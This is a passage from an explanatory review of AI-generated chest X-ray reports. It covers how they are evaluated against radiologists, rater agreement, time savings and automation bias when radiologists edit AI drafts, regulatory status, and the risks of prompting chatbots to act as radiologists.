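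Raters can choose the report they prefer, mark the errors in each one, or grade whether it is good enough to use. These methods can give very different impressions of the same system. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues compared their model Flamingo-CXR with clinicians in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in November 2024. According to *ChestX-Transcribe*, radiologists considered the generated report preferable or equivalent to the clinician's in 56.1% of intensive care cases and 77.7% of X-rays from other inpatients and outpatients. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* reviews the 2023 version of the work, in which radiologists also marked errors. They found 0.29 clinically significant errors per generated report, almost three times the 0.10 per original report.

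"Preferable or equivalent" also counts every tie in the model's favor. Suppose raters prefer the model's report in 25% of cases and the clinician's in 40%, and see no difference in 35%. The model's report is then preferable or equivalent in 60% of cases, which looks good on its own, but the clinician's is preferable or equivalent in 75%.

In a larger study, published in *Radiology* in 2025, Hong and colleagues trained a specialist model on more than 8 million X-rays with their reports. According to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*, four radiologists not otherwise involved in the study rated reports by the model, by radiologists and by GPT-4 with vision. They accepted 70.5% of the specialist model's reports, 73.3% of the radiologists' and 29.6% of GPT-4's. But when they ranked the three, the specialist model's report came first in 60.0% of cases, and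 the radiologists' reports most often came second. This may be because radiologists favor fuller, tidier reports when ranking, while a single serious error is enough to make a report unacceptable.

The specialist model found 83.2% of 2,190 abnormalities across 13 types, and 95.3% of the pneumothoraces. EMJ doesn't report specificity, so these figures don't show how many false alarms the model raised.

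Lim and colleagues used RADPEER, a scale the American College of Radiology developed for radiologists to check each other's work. A score of 1 means the rater agrees with the report, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an unacceptable one. The letter "b" marks a clinically significant miss. The raters also graded whether each report was acceptable as written or with minor changes. Each percentage below comes from 1,434 ratings, three for each of 478 patients.

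| Author of the report | Unacceptable significant miss (3b) | Any significant miss (2b or 3b) | Acceptable, at most minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% |

AIRead, the commercial product in which two authors hold shares, did better than the hospital's radiologists on all three measures. The four open models made more unacceptable misses than the radiologists.

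The raters graded the language separately, and this result matters most for persona prompts. They considered the language clear in 88.0% of Lingshu's reports and 78.1% of the radiologists', although Lingshu had by far the most serious misses. MedGemma had the least clear language (69.7%) but the fewest unacceptable misses of the four open models. A prompt that made reports sound more professional could therefore raise the clarity ratings without changing the misses.

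### How many raters, and how far they agree

Using one rater per case takes less of radiologists' time but doesn't show how much the verdict depends on the rater. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023), which introduced Google's Med-PaLM M, assigned each of 246 cases to one radiologist from a pool of four. Raters preferred the 84-billion-parameter version's report to the hospital's original in 40.5% of cases. In a separate task, they judged the generated findings alongside the hospital's report, which was labeled as the reference. Seeing the reference makes omissions easier to spot, but it also encourages raters to treat every departure from it as a mistake.

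Having many raters doesn't make up for having few patients. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) had six physicians compare generated and original reports on ten X-rays, and their votes were almost evenly split. The paper concludes that the generated reports are clinically comparable in quality to the originals. But if a system made a dangerous error in one of every 20 reports, a random sample of ten would contain no such error about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

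The raters must also work independently. In *CPVB-RG* (October 2026), one radiologist assessed each of 135 generated reports and two others then reviewed the assessments. Reviewers who know the first verdict are likely to accept it, so the procedure can catch mistakes but can't measure how well the radiologists agree.

In *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist sorted 100 of the system's reports by the harm they could do. Errors such as a missed pneumothorax counted as an immediate risk, and errors such as an undetected enlarged heart counted as a long-term risk.

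| Risk to the patient | All errors | Ignoring tubes, lines and other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 48% | 36% |
| Long-term | 35% | 30% |
| Both (also counted in the rows above) | 17% | 16% |
| None | 34% | 50% |

A second radiologist, using the same definitions, put only 55 of the 100 reports in the same category as the first. Cohen's kappa was 0.30, which implies that about 35 matches would be expected by chance. The weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.45. The 48% figure could therefore have been quite different with another reader, although only a very lenient one would have judged these reports safe. The same system had scored higher than MAIRA-2 on GREEN, the automatic metric (0.327 to 0.245).

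Mondal and colleagues also had language models rewrite 100 of the system's reports to list only the abnormal findings. The radiologist rated all 100 rewrites from each of the two best models as safe. The originals appear to be the reports from the first test, nearly half of which carried an immediate risk. If so, the radiologist must have judged whether each rewrite was faithful to the draft, not whether it was safe for the patient.

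Raters disagree about reports written by radiologists as well as those generated by AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (2023), six emergency physicians rated reports by an AI system, the hospital's radiologists and remote radiologists from a teleradiology service. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.51 and 0.54 for all three.

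### The hospital's report as a standard

Most studies compare the model's report with the one in the hospital's files because it already exists. That report records one radiologist's reading under working conditions. In the Seoul study, other radiologists found a clinically significant miss in 30.3% of their ratings of such reports, and they found 25.7% of them unacceptable without major changes. The acceptance rate in Hong and colleagues' study was almost the same. If about a quarter of the original reports don't meet the raters' standard, a model can match them and still read X-rays poorly.

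Lim and colleagues warn that their radiologists may have performed worse than usual. Residents wrote most of the reports until February 2024, when a nationwide strike left board-certified radiologists to do the emergency work on top of their normal duties. The results were similar for both groups' reports, so inexperience doesn't explain the misses. Raters' expectations may explain some of them, because a five-word report is normal in Korea and a rater who expects a full description could mark it down for what it leaves out.

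Rates like these also vary with the setting and the definition. In the review of MAIRA-X by Sharma and colleagues, only 3.0% of the Mayo Clinic's original reports contained a clinically significant error. The generated reports had a higher rate ($p = 0.006$), even though the two sources had a similar share of acceptable sentences. A single bad sentence has little effect on that share, but it may determine the treatment.

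The findings and impression sections of a single hospital report can even conflict with each other. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares the disease labels drawn from each section of MIMIC-CXR reports. Kappa averaged 0.31 across four conditions and was 0.33 for pleural effusion. Some of this disagreement is deliberate, because radiologists leave what they consider unimportant out of the impression. A generated report that reproduced the findings perfectly could still look inaccurate to someone who judged it by the impression.

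One example in *TransXplainRRG* shows how context affects what the hospital's original report includes. That report describes a newly inserted PICC line, a long catheter that runs from the arm to a large vein near the heart, and calls the image otherwise unchanged. The generated report mentions a pacemaker, which the original omits, probably because it had been there before. Mondal and colleagues credit their model with finding it. But the generated report presents the pacemaker as new and omits the PICC line, which was the reason for the examination. The radiologist who evaluated the report counted that omission as an immediate risk.

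Alternatively, other radiologists can interpret the image without seeing the old report. This avoids the original author's slips, but the image is just as hard to read. In the same 2026 comparison, people who labeled MIMIC-CXR images agreed fairly well on pleural effusion (a kappa of 0.62) and hardly at all on lung opacity (0.11). *CheXthought* (2026) reports more agreement on 22,712 X-rays that at least two people had read. The kappa between groups of readers was 0.75 to 0.77 when one group was fully qualified radiologists. It was only 0.23 for "pleural other", a catch-all label for conditions that readers tend to name individually. The choice of labels can therefore raise or lower the measured agreement among the same radiologists.

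A better control would be a second radiologist's report, written from the same image and information and mixed in with the generated ones. If raters prefer the model's report to the original no more often than they prefer the second radiologist's, the model has shown no advantage over a second radiologist. CT scans, as in the Seoul study, provide a further check, but only for patients whose doctors ordered both a chest X-ray and a CT.

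### Normal and abnormal X-rays

Healthy patients are easy to report on, since a fixed report that calls everyone normal is usually right about them. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) published the largest comparison of normal and abnormal cases in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*. They ran a competition from December 2024 to March 2025 in which 24 models wrote findings for ReXrank's private test set, which comes from 67 US institutions. They used software, not radiologists, to compare these findings with the hospitals' reports.

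MedVersa's reports had no significant error for 89.0% of the normal examinations and 43.3% of the abnormal ones. MAIRA-2's figures were 92.0% and 42.0%. Under a stricter standard, which allowed no error that called for action, MedVersa's figure for abnormal examinations fell to 11.7%. Some of the gap between normal and abnormal examinations comes from the method, because an abnormal report contains more statements that can differ from the reference and often refers to earlier images, which the models did not consistently receive. A second radiologist would not always have matched the original report either. But even half of the gap would be too large for a system whose reports nobody checks.

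As with accuracy in triage, a model's overall score therefore depends on the mix of patients. In the 2023 emergency study, 67.2% of the X-rays were normal, and with that mix about 74% of MedVersa's reports would have no significant error. Only five of the 100 reports that Mondal and colleagues tested came from normal X-rays, and with their mix the share would be about 46%.

When most patients are healthy, as 800 of 1,000 are in this invented example, a model can match radiologists on average and still fail the patients who most need a correct report.

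| Acceptable reports | Radiologists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 800 healthy patients | 736 (92%) | 784 (98%) |
| 200 ill patients | 168 (84%) | 120 (60%) |
| All 1,000 patients | 904 (90.4%) | 904 (90.4%) |

The radiologists write 32 unacceptable reports on ill patients and the model writes 80, but a reader who saw only the last row would conclude that the two are equivalent.

Dividing patients into healthy and ill is not enough either, because the most dangerous conditions are rare. The 500 emergency patients in the 2023 study included four with a pneumothorax. A model that missed all four would lose less than one percentage point of overall acceptability. In Seoul, MedGemma's rate of significant misses did not differ reliably from the radiologists' (27.9% versus 30.3%), and the raters found about as many of its reports usable without any change (42.9% versus 43.5%). But CT scans showed that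 it had missed most of the pneumothoraces the radiologists found. There were too few cases for a precise estimate, and the averages do not show the problem.

*CPVB-RG* usefully sampled its 135 cases by disease, drawing them from 14 categories in proportions that did not reflect how common each condition is. The radiologists judged 60.7% of the reports completely correct and 4.4% (six reports) completely wrong. Another 28.9% had minor omissions, and the paper includes these in its headline figure of 89.6% correct. With so few cases, the true rate of completely wrong reports could plausibly be from 2% to 9%. The radiologists rated no human reports for comparison, so the study can't show whether another radiologist would have done better on the same difficult cases.

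A more recent comparison with radiologists found the same trade-off as the Seoul study. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study of several groups of patients in which 88.4% of the generated reports were acceptable, similar to the radiologists' share, but the generated reports were less likely than the radiologists' to be usable without revision. They identified more of the abnormalities that needed follow-up but also contained more false alarms. Most thoracic radiologists in an accompanying survey did not consider them reliable enough to replace a radiologist's report.

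### Differences between hospitals and countries

In Tanno and colleagues' 2023 study, radiologists rated the generated report at least as good as the original for 43% of the US cases and 60% of the Indian ones. The difference probably has more to do with the patients than the countries, since the later version of the study divides the cases into intensive care and less severe ones and finds a gap in the same direction. The original reports may also have differed in quality. A generated report looks better beside a hastily written one, so a preference rate from one hospital can't be applied to another.

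Zhang and colleagues ranked their 24 models separately at 30 sites in the United States. MAIRA-2 came first at eight sites and seldom fell below sixth place. MedVersa, first overall, came first at several sites but between 17th and 20th at three others. A small change in score at one site can move a model many places, because the first and twentieth models scored 0.475 and 0.446 overall on the measure used for ranking. Even so, first place on a national test is a poor guide to which model will do best in a particular hospital.

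### Examination results and the newest general-purpose models

Developers also test their models on the examinations that radiologists have to pass. Mall and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Harrison.Rad 1.5, report that it was the only system in their evaluation to pass a short-case examination that they simulated themselves. They modeled it on part of the FRCR 2B, which doctors take to become Fellows of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists. They set the pass mark by the Angoff method, in which experts estimate how likely a barely competent candidate is to answer each question correctly and add up the estimates. The developers had earlier reported that the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1, scored 51.4 out of 60 on a simulation of another part of the examination, the "rapids", while every other model they tested scored below half. Between 40% and 59% of human candidates pass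 the real rapids at their first attempt.

An examination tests whether a model can recognize a set of known conditions, but not whether it can write reports on ordinary patients for weeks without a dangerous error. Independent ratings of Harrison.Rad 1, which Mall and colleagues also cite, were less favorable than its examination score. In the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, 113 participants made 2,840 evaluations of reports on 117 cases. They rated 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. This 14-point gap is much wider than the one in Hong and colleagues' study, and it is the better guide to how well a model that does well on an examination writes reports.

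A 2026 comparison in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* by radiologists in Boston, Stanford and Seoul also included Harrison.Rad 1. Every reader chose its reports most often, from 39.2% to 66.5% of the time depending on the reader. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 was the least popular, chosen 5.7% to 9.4% of the time. Yet it invented content less often than the specialist MAIRA-2 (10.8% versus 19.3%), so the readers must have had other reasons for disliking its reports, which may have been style or omissions. That would be another case of preferences not matching error rates.

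The newest general-purpose model in these blinded ratings is Gemini 2.5, which is no longer current. Mall and colleagues evaluated GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, but they were comparing these models with their own product, and they scored the answers with their own software, which matches findings and diagnoses. Their results can't replace blinded ratings by radiologists.

These studies compare models, not prompts, so they cannot show whether a radiologist role improves a report. The closest evidence is a test of rewriting instructions in *TransXplainRRG*. One prompt told Llama 3 8B that it was reading the report "as a normal reader" and asked it to put the sentences in a fixed anatomical order, and 66 of 100 results had no errors. When Mondal and colleagues dropped that phrase and split the task into two prompts, one for sorting the sentences and one for joining them, 85 had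 no errors. The split is the more likely cause of the improvement, but the researchers changed the role and the instructions together, and the model worked only from text.

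## Radiologists working from AI drafts

In the ratings above, radiologists judged uncorrected generated reports. Radiologists who start from AI drafts and correct them usually finish faster, and studies have not found that their signed reports are worse on average. The main danger is a draft that sounds right but is wrong, because radiologists often follow it.

### From the draft to the signature

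Northwestern Medicine, a network of 12 hospitals based in Chicago, built a drafting system and put it into daily use in November 2023. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues evaluated it in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (JAMA Network Open, June 2025). As soon as the images are complete, a server collects them with information from the patient's record, and a model drafts a report in about three seconds. The radiologist selects a template in the usual reporting software, which opens with the draft filled in, then compares the draft with the images, edits it and signs. The system logs the draft, the final report and the time taken.

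The model has about 211 million parameters, roughly a twentieth of the smallest MedGemma. It receives the current images and one earlier examination side by side, with text giving the type of examination, the reason for it, the time since the earlier one and the radiologist's name. The name is the closest thing in this system to a persona prompt. Unlike "an experienced radiologist", it refers to a particular person, and since the model learned from the network's own reports, it may bring out that radiologist's habits of wording.

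Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues measured the editing with the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{words replaced} + \text{words added} + \text{words deleted}}{\text{words in the draft}}$$

The median rate of word changes was 0.31 for chest X-rays, so a typical 40-word draft had about 12 changes. This rate doesn't measure how many of the changes corrected mistakes. Suppose a draft reads "Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." but the effusion is on the right. Changing "left" to "right" corrects a dangerous error and gives a rate of 1/8, or 0.13. Replacing "Mild cardiomegaly" with "The heart is mildly enlarged" doesn't change the medical meaning but gives a rate of 5/8, or 0.63.

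### Errors that review can miss

False findings are the easiest errors to catch because the radiologist can check the image for whatever the draft names. Omissions are harder because nothing in the draft prompts the radiologist to look for the missing finding. A radiologist who has just seen an effusion can easily miss that the draft puts it on the wrong side, since only one word in the sentence is wrong. Checking that a finding is "unchanged" requires opening the earlier image.

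Nobody planted errors in the Northwestern drafts, so the evaluation can't show what share of errors the radiologists caught. A side test on pneumothorax gives some indication. From February to April 2024, software searched the drafts of 97,651 examinations for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed prompt attention, without showing its alerts to the staff. It flagged 24 of the 33 such cases in the radiologists' final reports. The drafts for the other nine stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists reported one in each, though they described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain.

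These nine cases show that radiologists can find what a draft leaves out, but not all of the radiologists were working from the drafts. The test also used the final report as the correct answer, so it would not count a pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed.

Drafts can also reveal human mistakes. In one flagged case, an emergency department sent a patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, then called the patient back six hours later. The alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, compared with 24.5 minutes for the radiologists' own notifications.

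### How much time drafts save

In their main comparison, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists had reported from drafts, 81.7% of them chest X-rays, with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before first using the model. Average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds with a margin of error of 21.5. They report a total saving of more than 63 hours, but multiplying the average saving by the number of X-rays gives about 98 hours, so the total is uncertain.

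Radiologists who did not use the model showed no change over the period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the result. But the study was not randomized. Radiologists had to select the template with the draft, so they may have used it more often for easy cases. Many of the researchers have pending patent applications.

In a more controlled study in *Radiology*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays in two sessions, one without drafts and one with them, according to MedImaging International's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* (2025). AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* identifies the model as AIRead, the commercial product that did well in the Seoul study. Reading time averaged 34.2 seconds without drafts and 19.8 seconds with them, a 42% reduction. The drafts may not account for all of it, because practice and memory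 can speed up the second session when the same people read the same images twice.

Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes a trial in which AI drafts cut reading time for chest X-rays by about a quarter. The radiologists accepted more of the drafts as the trial went on, which could mean that they had learned when to trust them or that they were checking less carefully. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* reports that efficiency at Northwestern rose by nearly a quarter across 52,230 CT examinations.

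Some drafts take more time to correct than they save. In an October 2026 article, *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads*, Yesil warns that doctors spend the time they save on correcting the software's mistakes. The article summarizes Huang, Zhu and Ni's 2026 review of 101 studies, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*.

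Yesil combines two results as if they came from one study, but the review attributes them to separate studies and supports a weaker claim. In the first, AI assistance shortened the reading of brain MRI scans. In the second, a model wrote impressions from findings that were already in text form. Radiologists took longer to edit these than the comparison impressions and changed more words on average (12.32 versus 5.74). The second study involved no image reading, so it provides little evidence about drafts written from X-rays.

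| Task | Without AI | With AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays in live care, Northwestern | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | 16% shorter |
| Chest X-rays, five-reader study | 34.2 s | 19.8 s | 42% shorter |
| Brain MRI scans | 61 s | 53 s | 13% shorter |
| Editing an impression | 12.20 s | 18.29 s | 50% longer |

Only 11 of the 101 studies measured time or editing effort, and Huang, Zhu and Ni rated the certainty of that evidence very low. They judged the risk of bias high in 72 studies, serious in 14 and low in none.

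Simple arithmetic explains how drafts can help in one setting and slow people down in another. Let $w$ be the time a radiologist needs to write a report from scratch, $v$ the time to check a draft, $c$ the time to correct a bad one and $p$ the share of drafts that need correcting. The average time saved per report is then

$$w - v - p\,c$$

With invented values of 20 seconds for writing a report, 8 for checking a draft and 25 for correcting one, drafts save time as long as fewer than 48% of them need correction. At 30% they save 4.5 seconds per report, and at 60% they add 3 seconds. Hospitals with sicker patients will have more drafts to correct, and careful radiologists will take longer to check each one. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software that marks possible abnormalities can also slow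 radiologists down, because they must work out which of its detections are false.

### The quality of the signed reports

At Northwestern, radiologists rated 800 final reports, half of them written from AI drafts, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality. Addenda, which are corrections added after signing, were about equally common (17 with drafts and 16 without).

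Neither result rules out a modest increase in harmful errors. An addendum appears only if somebody notices the mistake, and 800 reports are too few to measure changes in rare errors. If 4.8% of reports had a significant error in one group and 3.3% in the other, a study would need about 2,700 reports per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Those two percentages come from a much larger comparison, covering more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray examinations, that the medical AI company Aidoc released on November 30, 2026. Aidoc makes the drafting tool First Read and called the results preliminary. Imaging Technology News published the release as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent specialists rated the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which radiologists had used First Read.

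| Measure | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports the reviewers agreed with | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray reports with a discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT reports the reviewers agreed with | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT reports with a discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.4% | 2.4% |

Aidoc gives the reduction in discrepancies for chest X-rays as 31%, which amounts to 15 fewer per 1,000 reports. This is the best evidence so far that drafts might improve signed reports, and the blinding makes enthusiasm for AI a less likely explanation. But the value of this evidence depends on whether the two groups of reports were comparable. If the radiologists who used First Read were more skilled or had easier cases, their reports would have had fewer discrepancies even without the software.

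The five-reader study measured accuracy directly on 258 of its X-rays. With AIRead drafts, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions and from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum. Results for individual readers were more mixed. Their sensitivity for abnormalities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them, so the reader with the lowest sensitivity gained at least 16.9 points. Specificity ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and from 85.2% to 87.3% with them, so the reader with the highest specificity lost at least 6.1 points.

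The drafts made the five radiologists perform more alike. The one who missed the most improved, and the one with the highest specificity got worse. This would happen if each of them moved partway toward the same draft.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives, whatever its source. An AI draft can cause both, because it comes from a machine and the radiologist usually sees it before forming an opinion.

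Whether this does harm depends on how often the draft is wrong. Suppose that a radiologist working alone misses 15% of pneumothoraces. If the draft mentions the pneumothorax, the same radiologist misses only 3%, but if the draft leaves it out, the radiologist looks less carefully and misses 30%. With $d$ as the share of pneumothoraces that the draft omits, the radiologist's overall miss rate is

$$0.30\,d + 0.03\,(1 - d)$$

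In the Seoul study, AIRead missed two of nine pneumothoraces and MedGemma missed seven. If those rates held generally, a radiologist with these hypothetical habits would miss 9% of cases with AIRead's drafts and 24% with MedGemma's. The drafts would do more harm than good if they omitted more than about 44% of cases, which is most likely for rare conditions because models omit those most often.

The timing of an AI system's explanation also matters. In a study of skin images published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, people relied on the system more when they read its explanation before making their own assessment, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The article suggests asking users to commit to a first opinion before they can see the AI's answer.

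A radiologist could read the X-ray before opening the AI draft. That would weaken anchoring, but it might also remove some of the draft's benefit. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) cites research in which early suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses and late ones hardly did. Early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong, so it can cause anchoring as well as improve diagnoses.

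### How the form of an explanation changes reliance

Spitzer and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested whether the way a model presents its answer affects how readily radiologists follow it. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a diagnosis in free text. One group had no help. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

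The table shows how often GPT-4's first answer was right, how often the radiologists adopted it, and how much more accurate they were than the group without help. The two middle columns cover cases where the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong.

| Form of advice | GPT-4 correct | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% | 5.0 points |
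| Ranked list of five | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% | 12.2 points |

Only the step-by-step argument produced a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues think the argument lets radiologists check the reasoning and notice where it fails, while a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages them from considering others. Length can't explain the difference, because the lists and the arguments were both around 200 words long.

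The 80% figure rests on only 20 cases. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven of them when it gave a list and in four when it argued step by step. The wrong cases were not all the same, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. GPT-4's higher accuracy when arguing step by step also accounts for part of the gain. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three forms were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step argument had no significant advantage, although it kept one in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The model is long outdated and the study used quiz cases rather than chest X-rays, so the result is better evidence that format matters than that any one format is best.

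The finding is also relevant to prompts that assign a radiologist role and ask for several possible diagnoses, as the role prompt in *MAM* did. Such prompts might help the model reach the right answer but also make a wrong one harder for a human reader to reject.

The skin study in *Nature Medicine* suggests the opposite. According to HospiMedica, clinicians did best when they received only the model's prediction, and people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. An explanation probably helps only if the reader can check it. A radiologist can check "the corner of the right lung is blunt" against the image, but "the overall appearance favors an effusion" doesn't name a specific finding to look for.

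Readers are also poor judges of how explanations affect them. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) found that the type of AI explanation affected physicians' accuracy on chest X-rays and their trust in the AI, even when the physicians were unaware of the effect. Radiologists in the Spitzer study found the formats about equally helpful but did not benefit equally from them. A hospital therefore can't reliably choose a format by asking radiologists which they find most helpful.

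### Who follows wrong advice

Expertise gives readers some protection against wrong AI advice. RT Medical describes a study by Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which ten readers interpreted chest images with advice from a large language model. When the model gave a wrong diagnosis with a well-written explanation, readers who specialized in that kind of imaging resisted it, while the others tended to accept it. The model's expressed confidence also affected whether its advice helped. This is a reason for caution about expert roles, which made models more confident in the text-only tests.

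The skin study found a similar pattern in a wider range of people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the study had nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

Less expert readers are the least able to reject a wrong draft, but they also gain the most from good advice. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment in which 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine assessed eight chest X-rays with AI advice. The improvement was among the non-radiologists.

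In the Spitzer study, radiologists working on cases from their own subspecialty were about 13 points more accurate with the step-by-step argument than without help, a gain similar to the whole group's. This is consistent with the Seoul result because the Spitzer study measured the overall benefit of advice that was usually right, while Lee and colleagues looked at what happened when the advice was wrong.

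### What regulators have decided

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives some devices a breakthrough designation while their makers are still developing them. Iversen (2026) explains in *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough designation for AI radiology report drafting tool* that the designation is for software aimed at an unmet clinical need and may speed up a company's dealings with the agency. The company still has to submit its evidence and obtain clearance or approval before it can sell the product, and the FDA can refuse.

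Three drafting products had FDA breakthrough status by early December 2026. Cognita CXR received it in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. The third product is from Harrison.ai, the company behind Harrison.Rad, and its designation became public in December. According to Aidoc (2026), First Read's designation covers software that analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. The November results for First Read also included CT scans, which that description doesn't mention. MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting* states that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved First Read, and Aidoc still called it investigational when it released the November results.

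South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety decides whether hospitals there may use products such as AIRead-CXR, and its decisions do not apply in the United States.

Drafting tools are harder to assess than the pneumothorax detectors already on the market, which look for a single condition. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues put the sensitivity of those detectors at 63% to 90% and their specificity at 98% to 100%. One such pair of numbers can't describe the accuracy of a full report, which can be right about the effusion and wrong about the breathing tube. Regulators also have to consider how radiologists use the text.

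Demand for the tools is nonetheless strong. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites a study in which patients' waits for outpatient scan interpretations more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. The products are meant to help radiologists, not replace them. In a debate that RSNA reported in February 2026, Dr. Hong argued that generative models can't take legal responsibility for their interpretations and that they still invent findings in place of rare or subtle ones. On that view, AI can help draft reports but is "just not ready to sign them".

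### A chatbot with a radiologist role

The results in this section are specific to the systems and settings studied. Northwestern's model was trained on the network's own reports and receives the earlier examination and the reason for the new one. It also leaves a record of every draft and correction, which the hospital could use to find out if the drafts got worse. Aidoc has at least had reviewers compare signed reports written with and without its product.

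A general-purpose chatbot told "You are an experienced radiologist" has none of this unless somebody supplies it. The prompt doesn't show how often the chatbot misses a pneumothorax. A radiologist who pastes in an X-ray and edits the answer still works from an AI draft and is just as exposed to anchoring, but can't assume that the time savings or error rates of AIRead or First Read apply. The developer may also replace the model behind the chatbot, which would make any local test out of date.

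The persona prompt could make the radiologist's job harder. A draft that sounds like a colleague's report gives fewer signs that it needs checking, and in the Seoul ratings the model with the most serious misses also had the clearest language. A plain list of findings with their locations might be safer, because the radiologist could check each one against the image.

Patients who use a chatbot this way usually can't tell from the X-ray which side the effusion is on, or whether there is one, and the skin study suggests that a fluent explanation will convince them whether or not it is correct.
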